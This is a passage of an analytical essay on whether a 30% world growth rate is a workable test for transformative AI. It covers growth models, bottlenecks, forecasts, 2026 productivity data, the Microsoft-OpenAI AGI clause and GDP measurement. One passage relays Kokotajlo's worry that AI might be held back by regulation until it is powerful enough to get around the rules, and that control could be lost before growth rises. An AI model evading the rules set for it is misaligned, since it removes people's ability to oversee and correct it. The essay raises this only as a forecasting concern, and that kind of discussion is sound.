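In most growth models, investment cannot sustain growth by itself. Davidson gives the example of adding machines to an economy while the number of workers and the technology stay the same. Eventually the workers are using as many machines as they can handle, and another machine adds very little. Growth then has to come from more people or better technology. AI that can do the workers' jobs removes this limit, because a firm can buy AI to operate the extra machines.

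Suppose machines can do every job. Output then rises in proportion to capital, and

growth rate = s ÷ v − δ

where s is the share of output that people invest, v is the value of the capital needed to produce one unit of output a year, and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. The table assumes that s is 25% and δ is 5%.

| Capital needed per unit of yearly output (v) | Growth rate |
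|---|---|
| 3.5 | 2% |
| 1 | 20% |
| 0.71 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 45% |

In the US, v is now about 3.5, so machines that matched workers at the same cost would leave the growth rate roughly unchanged. For growth to reach 30%, capital would have to produce about five times as much for its cost. If technology keeps improving, v keeps falling and the growth rate keeps rising. This is roughly how Davidson derives explosive growth from models that economists built to explain steady growth.

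*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) describes full automation of production as the situation in which machines can self-replicate. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reviews the arguments for and against AI automation accelerating growth. Part of the case for acceleration rests on increasing returns, meaning that doubling every input more than doubles output. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) adds that increasing returns may not be necessary, since the AI workforce could grow fast enough without them.

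Potlogea and Ho were surprised by how little automation it took to speed up growth in GATE, Epoch AI's model of AI automation. With their default settings, growth could exceed 20% a year once AI had automated 30% of economically useful tasks, and 30% a year once it had automated somewhere between 50% and 70%. They then added three sources of friction: AI developers who capture only part of the value of their research, investors who doubt that full automation is possible, and workers who cannot move to other tasks. Growth was still 12% a year with 40% of tasks automated, and it became explosive at around full automation.

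The model is much less convincing about timing. Its default settings give growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. The same settings imply that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, fifty times the $500 billion commitment to OpenAI's Stargate project. Potlogea and Ho offer several explanations for the gap, one being that investors may see something the model gets wrong.

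### The tasks that machines cannot do

Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, reviewed Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy and thought 30% growth very unlikely. His main reason, quoted in Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth*, was that the better technologies get, "the more we are left struggling with what those technologies don't do".

Farming shows how a large improvement in one industry can have little effect on total output. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in twelve hours with a single combine. Such machines made food cheap, and agriculture shrank from about half of US output to a couple of percent, so even a very large improvement in harvesting would now barely change the total. Computing shows a similar pattern. The number of calculations a dollar buys has risen by more than 30% a year for decades,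 while US productivity growth has, if anything, slowed.

Economists call this a Baumol effect, after William Baumol, and a simple model shows how strong it can be. Imagine an economy that uses only labour, spread evenly over many equally important tasks. How well more of one task can make up for less of another depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 0.5, a task that becomes 10% cheaper relative to the others is used only about 5% more, so total spending on it falls. Output is

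Y = (sum over all tasks of share × quantity^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

When σ is below 1, ρ is negative. Set the workforce, the quantity of each task and output all to 1, and let AI make a share f of the tasks free:

1. People can have as much of the free tasks as they like. A very large number raised to a negative power is close to zero, so these tasks drop out of the sum.
2. Every worker moves to the remaining tasks, and the quantity of each rises from 1 to 1 ÷ (1 − f).
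3. Output becomes ((1 − f) × (1 − f)^(−ρ))^(1/ρ), which simplifies to

Y = (1 − f)^(−1/(1 − σ))

| Share of tasks that become free | σ close to 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.6 times | 2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 8 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

The table gives some support to both sides. When σ is 0.5, unlimited free labour in half of all tasks only quadruples output, because the other half still needs people. But if people did only a tenth of the tasks, the economy could be a hundred times as rich as before, so bottlenecks alone do not rule out enormous gains.

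Jones and Davidson disagreed about this calculation. Jones thought that infinitely productive AI in half of all tasks would raise income per person by only 50%. Davidson set σ at two-thirds and got a fourfold rise, which assumes that workers stay in their old tasks. If they can all move, the rise is eightfold. Jones's figure is lower than even the first column allows, so it must include some further limit, such as workers who cannot easily change jobs.

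Real AI will not be free, but most of the gain in output would come well before its price reached zero. With σ at 0.5, making half of all tasks ten times cheaper raises output 2.3-fold, and making them a hundred times cheaper raises it 3.3-fold, while making them free would raise it fourfold. Once they are a hundred times cheaper, these tasks take up only 9% of spending, much as food takes up a small share in a rich country, so further improvements to the AI add little to total output.

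### A higher level of output or faster growth

The fourfold gain happens only once. If AI takes over the first half of tasks in ten years, it raises annual growth by about 15 percentage points during that time, compared with about 5 points if it takes thirty years. In either case, the economy ends up four times as large as it would have been, and growth then returns to its old rate.

Whether such a gain meets the growth criterion therefore depends as much on its speed as on its size. With ordinary growth of 3% a year, the fourfold gain would have to arrive within about six years to bring total growth to 30% a year. If it took ten years, growth would average 18% a year, below the bottom of Cotra's range.

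For growth to stay high, AI has to keep taking over a steady proportion of the remaining work. With σ at 0.5, the share of tasks people do must shrink by about 11% a year to hold growth at 30%, falling from 100% to 89%, then 79%, and to about 10% after twenty years. Customers may want people to do some of the remaining tasks. Understanding AI gives the examples of childcare and coffee shops, where customers pay for a human barista even though machines make excellent coffee.

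Invention is the other way to overcome limits on growth, but Jones doubted that it would work either. Self-driving cars would replace drivers, but building more of them would not get anyone across town faster and might add to the traffic. Large gains would require a new way to travel. AI could help invent one, but research often has to wait for experiments. If an AI needed a larger particle collider to test its theories, for example, building one would take years. Davidson replied that a growing population of AIs could turn to whatever people still valued, such as treatments that greatly extend life.

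Jones also objected to the factor of ten because it depends heavily on which early growth rate one starts from. He argued that history reliably shows growth can rise by about three percentage points, but it has never risen by anything like thirty. Davidson agreed that the ratio is sensitive to the starting rate, but pointed out that an economist in 1600 could have used the same argument to dismiss growth of 3%, and would have been wrong.

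By the end of the exchange, Jones and Davidson were closer to agreement than they had seemed. Jones found 30% growth more plausible if it lasted only about a decade, and Davidson agreed that it becomes less plausible the longer it lasts. Jones later told Understanding AI that robots able to match people both physically and mentally could produce "really rapid growth". He mainly doubted that AI would ever do so much of the economy's work.

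### Two models from 2026

Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, co-wrote two papers in 2026 that reach very different conclusions about growth.

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the institute of the AI company Anthropic, Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues (2026) modelled the US economy up to 2030. They divide work into tasks, set σ to 0.5, and let AI help with or take over tasks in management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62% of US workers. Each scenario specifies how many tasks AI can affect, how often people use it for those tasks and how much it helps. They do not assign probabilities to the scenarios.

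| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for them | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Output compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Growth over the year (2% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

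In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of what office workers and professionals do today, and 18% of workers from those occupations are unemployed. The paper describes this as a larger and faster change than any in economic history. Yet growth of 15.4% would not meet Cotra's threshold, even if the whole world matched it. If the United States grew that fast and the rest of the world grew by 3%, world growth would be about 5%, since the US produces roughly 15% of world output in international dollars.

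Much of that 15.4% is also a move to a higher level of output. In the model, AI use follows an S-shaped curve that eventually flattens out, and AI never does physical work. Korinek and colleagues leave out rapid progress in robots, which is largely why they stop at 2030.

Research adds little even in the extreme scenario, where the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger in 2030 than it would have been without AI. This is because research spending in the model is a share of GDP. If AI makes GDP 5% larger, the research budget also grows by 5%, and technology that was improving by 1% a year improves by at most 1.05%. New ideas also get harder to find as the stock grows. Korinek and colleagues call these effects "likely a lower bound" because discoveries in their model do not lead to further automation.

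*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors in which progress in one makes research in the others more productive. For instance, better chips might speed up work on software. This technological feedback loop and an economic one, in which higher output funds more research, can reinforce each other. In the model, growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

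A made-up example shows how the loops can together speed up progress when one alone would not. Suppose each 10% improvement in technology takes 20% more research effort than the last. If each improvement raises research effort by 15% through the technological loop, the next one takes about 4% longer, and progress slows down. If higher output also adds another 10% to research effort each time, the next improvement takes about 5% less time, and progress keeps speeding up.

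Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, assuming full automation of software research and only 5% automation elsewhere. In the simulation, growth rose to infinity within six years. Bottlenecks did not change this result as long as task automation advanced fast enough.

Neither paper settles the question, because each assumes much of its answer. Korinek and colleagues fix in advance how good AI will be in each year, so research by AI cannot produce better AI than the scenario allows. In Davidson and colleagues' model, the speed of automation determines the result, and nobody yet knows that speed. The papers suggest that AI that only does existing work more cheaply could leave growth well below a 20–30% threshold, even after taking over half of office work. AI that automates research has a much better chance of raising growth to that level.

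### What economists expect

Most economists expect neither outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 economists between October 2025 and February 2026, along with AI experts, forecasters with strong track records and members of the public. It describes several scenarios for 2030. In the "moderate" scenario, AI can run semi-autonomous laboratories and finish coding tasks that would take a person five days. In the "rapid" scenario, AI outperforms every software engineer and can run a company as well as a competent chief executive, while robots do nearly all industrial and household tasks faster than people.

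On average, the economists put the chance of moderate AI progress at 47% and of rapid progress at 14%. They still expected US growth to stay close to its historical trend, at about 2.5% a year up to 2050. When asked to assume rapid progress, they raised their median forecast to only 3.5%. They were very unsure of this forecast, with an 80% range of 1% to 7% for 2050, but even 7% is far below explosive growth.

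By 2050, the extra percentage point would make the US economy 25% larger than the economists otherwise expect. In the labour-only model with σ at 0.5, AI would produce that gain by making about 11% of tasks free. Even with σ close to zero, 20% would be enough. Those shares are small if robots can do almost everything in homes and factories, so the forecast makes sense only if people use the robots much less than they could, or if something else limits growth.

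Some of the economists noted that electrification, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Others pointed to the time needed to build power plants, chip factories and data centres, or to ageing populations, trade wars and political instability. Several doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth, since none ever has.

Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 US adults what AI would be able to do by 2030, how much people would use it and how much time it would save, but not how fast the economy would grow. Running the answers through their model gave median growth of 5.3% in 2030. This is well above what the economists forecast even for rapid AI progress, so much of the disagreement about growth seems to be about how the economy responds to AI rather than how good AI will become.

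### Output and AI in late 2026

In late 2026, world output was still growing by about 3% a year, even though AI models could often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more and had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

AI's effect on the economy is easiest to see in spending. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) estimates that the United States spends about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, on data centres and the equipment inside them, already more than it spent on the telecoms boom of the late 1990s. He used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate GDP without the boom, and found that this spending has raised GDP by only about 0.3%, or 0.6% if the accompanying rise in share prices is included.

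The effect is small mainly because US firms import most of the equipment, and imports do not count towards US GDP. They do count towards world output, because another country produced them, but the extra spending is only 1.3% of US GDP. The United States produces about a quarter of world output at market prices, so this is roughly 0.3% of the world total, built up over two years, which would be hard to notice in the growth rate.

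Building data centres is a cost of having AI. The case for faster growth depends on what people produce with AI, which should show up in productivity. US output per hour rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. In the third quarter alone it rose at an annual rate of 3.6%, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), but quarterly figures vary a good deal.

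Economists disagree about how much of the recent rise in US productivity growth is due to AI, and even about whether it is real. Furman finds the signs of an AI effect "debatable and not large". *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), concludes that the improvement probably has causes older than generative AI. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* argues that the apparent technology boom disappears after adjusting for hours worked or for how intensively firms use their equipment. Even if AI caused all of the improvement, the change would be modest. EIG, a US think tank, calculates that a lasting rise in productivity growth from 1.5% to 2.2% a year would make people 7% richer after a decade than they would otherwise be.

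The gap between what AI can do and what the economy produces may be due to delay. *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn’t more efficient* (Bove, 2026) compares it to the 1980s, when the economist Robert Solow joked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Productivity may even fall at first, while firms pay staff to work out how to use a new technology, and rise later, which economists call a J-curve. Furman told a Chinese business news site that perhaps 10% of firms had learned to use AI well and that most were not yet using it at scale (冯, 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*). He expected productivity growth to reach about 2.5% a year, not the 10% that some in Silicon Valley hope for. *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports that a Stanford AI expert was more optimistic and believed the "harvest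 phase" had already started.

Korinek and colleagues' figures for mid-2026 are consistent with delay. They estimate that AI affects about 14% of tasks, weighted by pay, and that people use it for about a tenth of the work in those tasks. If AI makes that work about 40% more productive, their formula gives a rise in total factor productivity (TFP) of only 0.3%, which is too small to detect in national statistics.

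AI could be transformative under Cotra's definition even if people were slow to adopt it, because the definition assumes that they use the software wherever it is profitable. On these figures, though, using AI for all the work in that 14% of tasks would raise TFP by only about 3%, or three years' worth of its usual growth. The estimate is cautious, since it draws on data from late 2025 and counts only tasks for which people already make significant use of Anthropic's Claude models. Still, faster adoption would not bring growth near a tenfold rise unless AI were useful for far more of the economy's work.

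If bottlenecks are the main obstacle, growth will stay low even as people use AI more, because the tasks it does will become cheap and the tasks it doesn't do will limit growth. Data from 2026 cannot distinguish this from a delay in AI's effects. In the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, growth hardly differs between the modest and extreme cases until after 2027.

AI may also have already raised output in ways that the statistics miss. RAND, a US research organisation, notes that GDP largely excludes free services such as chatbots, and that statisticians who miss improvements in quality will overstate inflation and so understate growth. These errors could plausibly hide a modest gain, but statisticians would have to miss nine-tenths of growth to report 3% when the true rate was 30%.

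## Whether a growth criterion can be checked

The last of the three reasons for the growth criterion is that anyone can look up whether it has been met. National statistical offices already measure output, and the IMF harmonises their figures and publishes a world total, as Our World in Data's *How fast is the global economy growing* explains. The economists who do this work don't need an opinion about AI. Two people who disagree about what machines can do could agree now on a growth rate, a data source and a deadline, and look up the result when the deadline arrives.

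### Trying to settle whether AGI has arrived

Microsoft and OpenAI had good reason to agree on a test for artificial general intelligence (AGI), because Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were to end once OpenAI achieved it. Willison (2026) traces the arrangement from 2019 in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which was too loose for a contract. In 2023 the companies reportedly adopted $100 billion in profit as the test. In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and that Microsoft would receive a share of revenue until the panel verified one. The companies dropped the test in April 2026, and under the new terms the payments continue through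 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026).

That September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era" but left users to decide whether the model qualified as AGI (Fried, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026). Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold.

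Other experts disagreed, for different reasons. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, told Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that he was confident Astra would fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI came years ago, with the first large language models, while the AGI pioneer Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would need far less data and computing power than today's. Even the result of a single test was open to argument, because it depended on the software used with the model. On ARC-AGI-3, which measures how well a system copes with unfamiliar environments, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests.

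Meanwhile, nobody claimed that the world economy was growing by 30% a year.

### What a growth claim has to specify

Growth figures avoid this kind of dispute only if the parties settle some details beforehand. The recovery of 2021, after the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, is a test case. That June, the World Bank (2021) forecast the fastest growth after any recession in 80 years.

The table compares figures from the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) with those that Arteta, Guénette and colleagues (2021) published in the World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects*. The last column is the average annual rate over both years.

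| Source | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | Average, 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMF, April 2026, international dollars | 3.0% | −2.7% | 6.7% | 1.9% |
| IMF, April 2026, market exchange rates | 2.6% | −3.0% | 6.5% | 1.6% |
| World Bank, June 2021 | 2.5% | −3.5% | 5.6% (forecast) | 0.9% |

The choice of series affects the threshold as well as the result. Between 2008 and 2017, world growth averaged 3.3% in international dollars but 2.4% at market exchange rates. A tenfold rise would therefore mean 33% growth on the first series and 24% on the second, so a forecast of a tenfold rise is ambiguous by nine percentage points unless it names the series.

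The parties also have to name an edition, because the figures keep changing. In October 2025, the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2025) put growth in 2021 at 6.4% at market exchange rates. By April 2026, more than four years after the year ended, the figure was 6.5%. A tenth of a point would matter only when growth is very close to the threshold, which is also where people would argue about whether it had been met.

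The biggest risk in checking a growth criterion is mistaking recovery from a slump for transformative growth. In 2021 the world economy grew at more than twice its usual rate, but its average growth over 2020 and 2021 was well below normal, and the World Bank expected output to end 2021 about 2% below its pre-pandemic projections. Small economies can have larger swings. Output in the Maldives fell by 32.9% in 2020 and rose by 37.5% in 2021, which exceeds a 30% threshold, but it was still about 8% below its 2019 level. Macao's economy grew by 75.3% in 2023 but was still a fifth smaller than before the pandemic.

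World output would have to fall by 23% before a return to its old level amounted to 30% growth. No recent recession has come close to that, but a large enough war or pandemic might, and some people expect AI to make such disasters more likely.

One possible rule would deal with all of this:

- Take the IMF's annual growth rates for world output in international dollars, in the edition published two Aprils after the year in question, and multiply them together to get a level of output for each year.
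- The claim is true if output in some year before 2050 is at least 2.2 times as large as in every year up to three years earlier.

Output takes three years of 30% growth to reach 2.2 times its starting level. The rule compares output with every earlier year, so a rebound from a slump does not count until the economy has far outgrown its previous peak. In the 2021 rebound, world output was only 7% larger than in 2018.

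National output figures might give an answer sooner than world figures. Kokotajlo agreed, in a comment under his essay on GDP, that output in the most advanced countries would be a better measure than world output, since growth would presumably accelerate there first. The countries would have to be chosen carefully, because a national economy can grow that fast for other reasons. Guyana would have passed the test above without any help from AI. Its economy grew about 6.5-fold between 2019 and 2025, an average of 36% a year, after offshore oil production began.

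### Realised, attributed and potential growth

People who say that AI will bring 30% growth may mean any of three things:

- Realised growth: world output grows by 30% a year.
- Attributed growth: world output grows by 30% a year because of AI.
- Potential growth: AI would make world output grow by 30% a year if people used it wherever that was profitable.

Published statistics can settle only the claim about realised growth.

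Checking how much growth AI caused requires a comparison with a world without AI, which cannot be observed. Economists have to estimate growth in that world with a model, as Furman did for the data-centre boom, so the answer depends on the model. Ordinary growth accounting does not isolate AI's contribution either. If an airline uses AI to plan routes that burn less fuel, the saving shows up in total factor productivity (TFP). Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, point out that TFP is the growth left over after counting measured inputs, so it reveals little about what caused that growth. They add that, in the case of steam power, tables of what each industry bought and sold would have recorded more steam engines and more cotton, but not the factory system that used the engines to process the cotton.

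Direct evidence about AI use is also limited. In two official UK surveys, from 2023 and 2024, about a fifth of firms were using or testing AI. Such surveys typically record whether a firm uses AI, but not how much the firm spends on it or on what kind.

Measuring AI's exact share of growth matters less when the economy is growing very fast. If world growth reached 30% and AI was the only plausible cause, few people would care whether AI caused 25 or 27 percentage points of it, unless the growth came from some other technology that AI had invented. If growth rose from 3% to 5%, the whole argument would be about how much of the increase AI caused.

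Cotra's definition is about potential growth. On AXRP she described a model that, "if you dropped it into the world today", would double the economy within a couple of years, with growth still accelerating after that. Software could therefore meet the definition while measured growth stays ordinary.

Laws could easily produce that result. The forum post *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* mentions people who expect governments to stop AI from changing fields such as housing and medicine. In a hypothetical case, AI could do 70% of all work at almost no cost, but licensing laws everywhere reserve most of that work for qualified people and leave AI only 10%. The table applies the labour-only model of bottlenecks to this case, assuming firms take ten years to adopt the AI and other sources contribute 3% growth. σ again measures how easily more of one task makes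 up for less of another.

| | Share of tasks AI does | Output compared with no AI | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under the licensing laws (σ = 0.5) | 10% | 1.2 times | 5% |
| Wherever profitable (σ = 0.5) | 70% | 11 times | 31% |
| Wherever profitable (σ close to 0) | 70% | 3.3 times | 16% |

Statisticians would report growth of 5%. By Cotra's wording, transformative AI would still have arrived if σ was 0.5, but not if σ was close to zero. Nobody could tell from the published figures which value of σ was right, because the economy would never have been able to adjust.

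It might help if one small country repealed its licensing laws as an experiment. But a small country can import machines, attract outside investors and sell its products abroad, as Guyana did, and the world as a whole cannot. Growth of 30% in that country would therefore be suggestive evidence about world growth at best.

Whether a model meets a growth criterion also depends on which economy it is added to. If weaker AI has already taken over the easy work by 2032, a model that would have transformed the economy of 2021 might add little. Cotra's "today" gives forecasters a fixed baseline, but the economy that statisticians measure moves further from it each year.

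The profit test for AGI had a similar weakness. By the reported wording, OpenAI needed systems with the "ability to generate" the $100 billion, but did not need to have earned it. The two companies could therefore have disagreed about whether the test had been met, even though it specified a dollar figure.

### The price of an answer that anyone can check

Realised growth is the easiest of the three claims to settle, but it can only be settled late, because developers must first build the AI, firms must adopt it, output must rise, and statisticians must record the rise. Under the three-year rule above, the world economy would have more than doubled before the claim came true, and the parties would then wait more than a year for the relevant edition of the IMF's figures.

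This is Kokotajlo's main objection. He thinks forecasters should care about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks of AI, and he sees a good chance that it will come years before growth speeds up. One reason is that a system that costs a million dollars a day to run is far too expensive to replace ordinary workers but might be well worth the money to a political faction. He also raises a possibility he takes from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, that regulation will keep AI out of the economy until it is powerful enough to get around the rules. Growth would then look normal until the rules stopped working.

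Kokotajlo's historical example is European conquest. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world growth did not pick up much until around 1850. Someone in Mexico or the Philippines who waited for growth to rise before responding would have acted far too late. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on such analogies, and accepts that the point of no return might come at the same time as faster growth or after it. Even so, anyone who uses growth as a warning is assuming that it will speed up before the point of no return.

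In the worst case, nobody would be able to check whether the criterion had been met, because looking up the growth figure requires a working IMF, national statistical offices that still send it data, and people who still want to know.

Official statistics add their own delay. According to Coyle and Poquiz, they reveal a transformation "only with long lags", because statisticians must first update their classifications, data collection methods and sometimes their concepts. The 2025 edition of the System of National Accounts, the international rulebook for measuring GDP, classifies AI as a distinct type of software. But statistical agencies do not yet collect data on which AI services firms buy, and existing surveys tend to group these purchases with other software.

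Free use, which GDP largely leaves out, is far more common than paid use. In May 2025, about 15.5 million people subscribed to OpenAI's standard paid service, out of an estimated 400 million who used its products each week. Statisticians often value the output of public services by the cost of providing them, so a benefits office that used AI to handle the same claims with half the staff could appear to produce less.

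Such gaps are too small to hide growth of 30%, but they could well hide the early part of the rise, from 3% to 4% or 5%, when a warning would be most useful.

### Using the target before anyone reaches it

Defenders of the growth criterion can accept all this and reply that they need the target mainly for forecasting. Open Philanthropy had to decide how to spend its money long before any statistics could show whether the criterion had been met. On AXRP, Cotra said the decision depended most on whether there was a plausible case, with a probability in the tens of percent, for transformative AI within ten to twenty years. If it were forty to eighty years away, slower projects, such as work with high school students, would look better. A grantmaker can act on such a forecast without seeing the outcome, provided everyone involved means the same thing by "transformative AI".

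A numerical target also commits forecasters to claims about the years in between. Someone who predicts in 2026 that growth will reach 30% in 2036, with the rate rising by the same proportion every year, also predicts about 6% growth in 2029 and 15% in 2033. If the IMF reports 3% for 2029, the forecaster will have to choose a later date or a much steeper path, and other people will be able to see the change.

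One check of this kind can already be made. In 2020, Kokotajlo described an argument he had heard: anyone who gave transformative AI a 50% chance by 2032 should give nearly the same chance to growth of 8% a year by 2025. World output grew by 3.4% in 2025, according to the IMF's April 2026 figures. That counts against an early date for anyone who accepted the argument, but Kokotajlo had rejected it. He thought growth might jump from 3% a year to 300% without stopping at 30%, if AI research sped up dramatically while firms were still adopting inventions from several years earlier. A forecaster who expects such a jump also expects ordinary growth until just before it, so years of ordinary growth are little evidence against their forecast.

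Kokotajlo would rather start with a vaguer definition that captures what people care about, and then try to make it precise. Microsoft and OpenAI tried to make a definition of AGI precise, with billions of dollars at stake, but eventually replaced it with a date.

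## What a single total leaves out

Haircuts, steel and software have no common unit, so statisticians multiply each quantity by its price before adding them up. The total therefore counts each thing at what people pay for it and leaves out anything without a price. Statisticians also have to choose which year's prices to use. This hardly matters in an ordinary year, but if AI made some goods far cheaper without changing the prices of others, the choice of year could determine whether measured growth exceeded 30%.

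### Old prices, new prices and a compromise

Suppose people spend $50 on good A and $50 on service B. AI makes A a thousand times cheaper, people buy a thousand times as much of it, and nothing about B changes. They still spend $50 on each.

| Prices used | Output before | Output after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old prices | 50 + 50 = 100 | 50,000 + 50 = 50,050 | 500-fold |
| New prices | 0.05 + 50 = 50.05 | 50 + 50 = 100 | 2-fold |
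| Usual compromise | | | 32-fold |

The compromise, which economists call a Fisher index, is the square root of the other two figures multiplied together, √(500.5 × 2.0) ≈ 32. A forecaster could report explosive growth or an ordinary boom from the same facts, depending on which prices they used. If the change took ten years, output would grow by 86% a year at old prices, 41% by the Fisher index and 7% at new prices.

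Most rich countries no longer rely on one year's prices. Their statisticians calculate each year's growth with prices from about that time, then link the yearly rates into a chain. Over a short period, a chained index grows by

sum over all goods of (share of spending × growth in quantity)

For example, if a good accounts for 20% of spending and grows by 10%, it adds two percentage points to total growth. Good A accounts for half of spending throughout, so the chained index also grows 32-fold.

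That answer depends on people wanting a thousand times as much of A. If they want only ten times as much, spending on A falls from $50 to 50 cents, and A ends up with almost no weight in the formula. If its price and quantity change steadily, chained output rises by about 41% over the ten years, or 3.5% a year. With the same pattern of demand, output would hardly rise any further even if A became free. Only the first case would count as explosive growth, although A becomes a thousand times cheaper in both.

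### Technologies that fade from the total

In *AI will not supercharge GDP growth* (2025), Adair Turner, a former chairman of Britain's financial regulator, expects much of what AI achieves to fade from output in this way. He imagines a drug, discovered with AI's help by 2070, that gives everyone a hundred years of perfect health. Automated factories make it with cheap fusion power, so it costs next to nothing and adds almost nothing to world output. "The more powerful a technology, the more rapidly it disappears from measured GDP," he writes. The Hoover Institution's *Beyond GDP* makes a similar argument about refrigerators, air conditioning and colour televisions, which greatly raised living standards as they went from rare luxuries to cheap commodities.

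Turner's other reason for expecting little growth is competition. If one law firm uses AI to check every precedent, its opponents will do the same, and neither side gains a lasting advantage. Companies that use AI to write more persuasive advertisements are in much the same position. AI could take over a lot of such work without giving customers more of anything they want.

The argument about prices is right about later growth but too strong about the transition. While a good is still expensive, each increase in its quantity adds a lot to measured growth, and a chained index keeps that growth after the price has fallen. Even in the second version of the example, A raised output by 41% before its contribution faded. How much a technology adds to output depends on how much people spend on it while it is still expensive and how much more of it they want as it gets cheaper.

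*What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* (Wentworth, 2021) applies a similar argument to forecasts of AI. US output is officially about six times its 1960 level. Yet Wentworth's laptop, smartphone, noise-cancelling earbuds, music service and internet connection would each have cost at least a hundred average annual incomes in 1960, if anyone could have made them at all. He attributes this gap to statisticians valuing past output at recent prices, which give transistors almost no weight and houses a lot. Measured output therefore mainly reflects the goods that technology has changed least. He concludes that the output curve could look smooth even after a huge jump in AI, so the smooth curve so far is no evidence that AI will advance smoothly.

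Readers who replied to *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* objected that the United States and most other rich countries use chained figures rather than fixed recent prices. Wentworth had mentioned this for the US, but thought it made little difference over long periods. It can make a large difference. In the first version of the example, chained figures show 32-fold growth, while new prices show twofold growth. His conclusion holds much better when people soon have enough of the cheaper good.

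Another reader thought cheap transistors should count for little in output, because a low weight reflects what people want more of. A transistor in 1960 might have helped to plan a flight to the moon, while an extra one in 2021 helped someone watch a video in higher definition, and people still needed houses. This is a reasonable defence of output as a guide to what one more unit of something is worth. But output is less useful to a forecaster who wants to know how much life has changed, because the first units of a new technology may change life far more than the last ones.

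In *Measuring AI's economic impact* (2025), the Cambridge economist Diane Coyle adds that output is at best a lagging indicator of structural change. Steam power and electricity took decades to show up in the statistics, and even then the measured gains in income were surprisingly modest. Coyle considers it absurd to conclude that they were not transformative. She suggests that the Victorians learned more about steam, railways and the telegraph from the novels of Charles Dickens and George Eliot than from official figures. Her examples are a problem for the growth criterion, which takes its factor of ten from the industrial revolution as a whole. A forecaster who applied that factor to steam power alone would probably have concluded that it was not transformative.

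### New goods that slow growth

These arguments leave open whether better statistics would solve the problem. Trammell (2026) argues in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* that they would not, because output can grow more slowly in a world where everyone is better off.

In his main example, an economy produces only food, and the quantity grows by 5% a year. Someone then invents the string quartet. Performances become more plentiful by only 1% a year, and since people can eat only so much, they gradually spend more of their money on music. When music takes 80% of spending, output grows by

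0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 1% = 1.8%

People have as much food as they would have had without quartets, and they have music too, but growth has fallen by almost two-thirds. If musicians later stopped playing, measured output would fall below what it would have been if nobody had ever invented quartets, even though people in both worlds would have the same food and no music. The chained total depends on the route an economy has taken as well as on what it produces now.

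Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, thinks the same could happen after machines have taken over all work. Digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* are already free and unlimited, so readers spend their money on new books. AI might make every existing good almost as plentiful while inventing new ones that remain scarce for a time. If spending kept moving to the newest goods, growth could stay moderate even though production of older goods had soared. Unlike an ordinary bottleneck, this one could occur even if machines could do every task.

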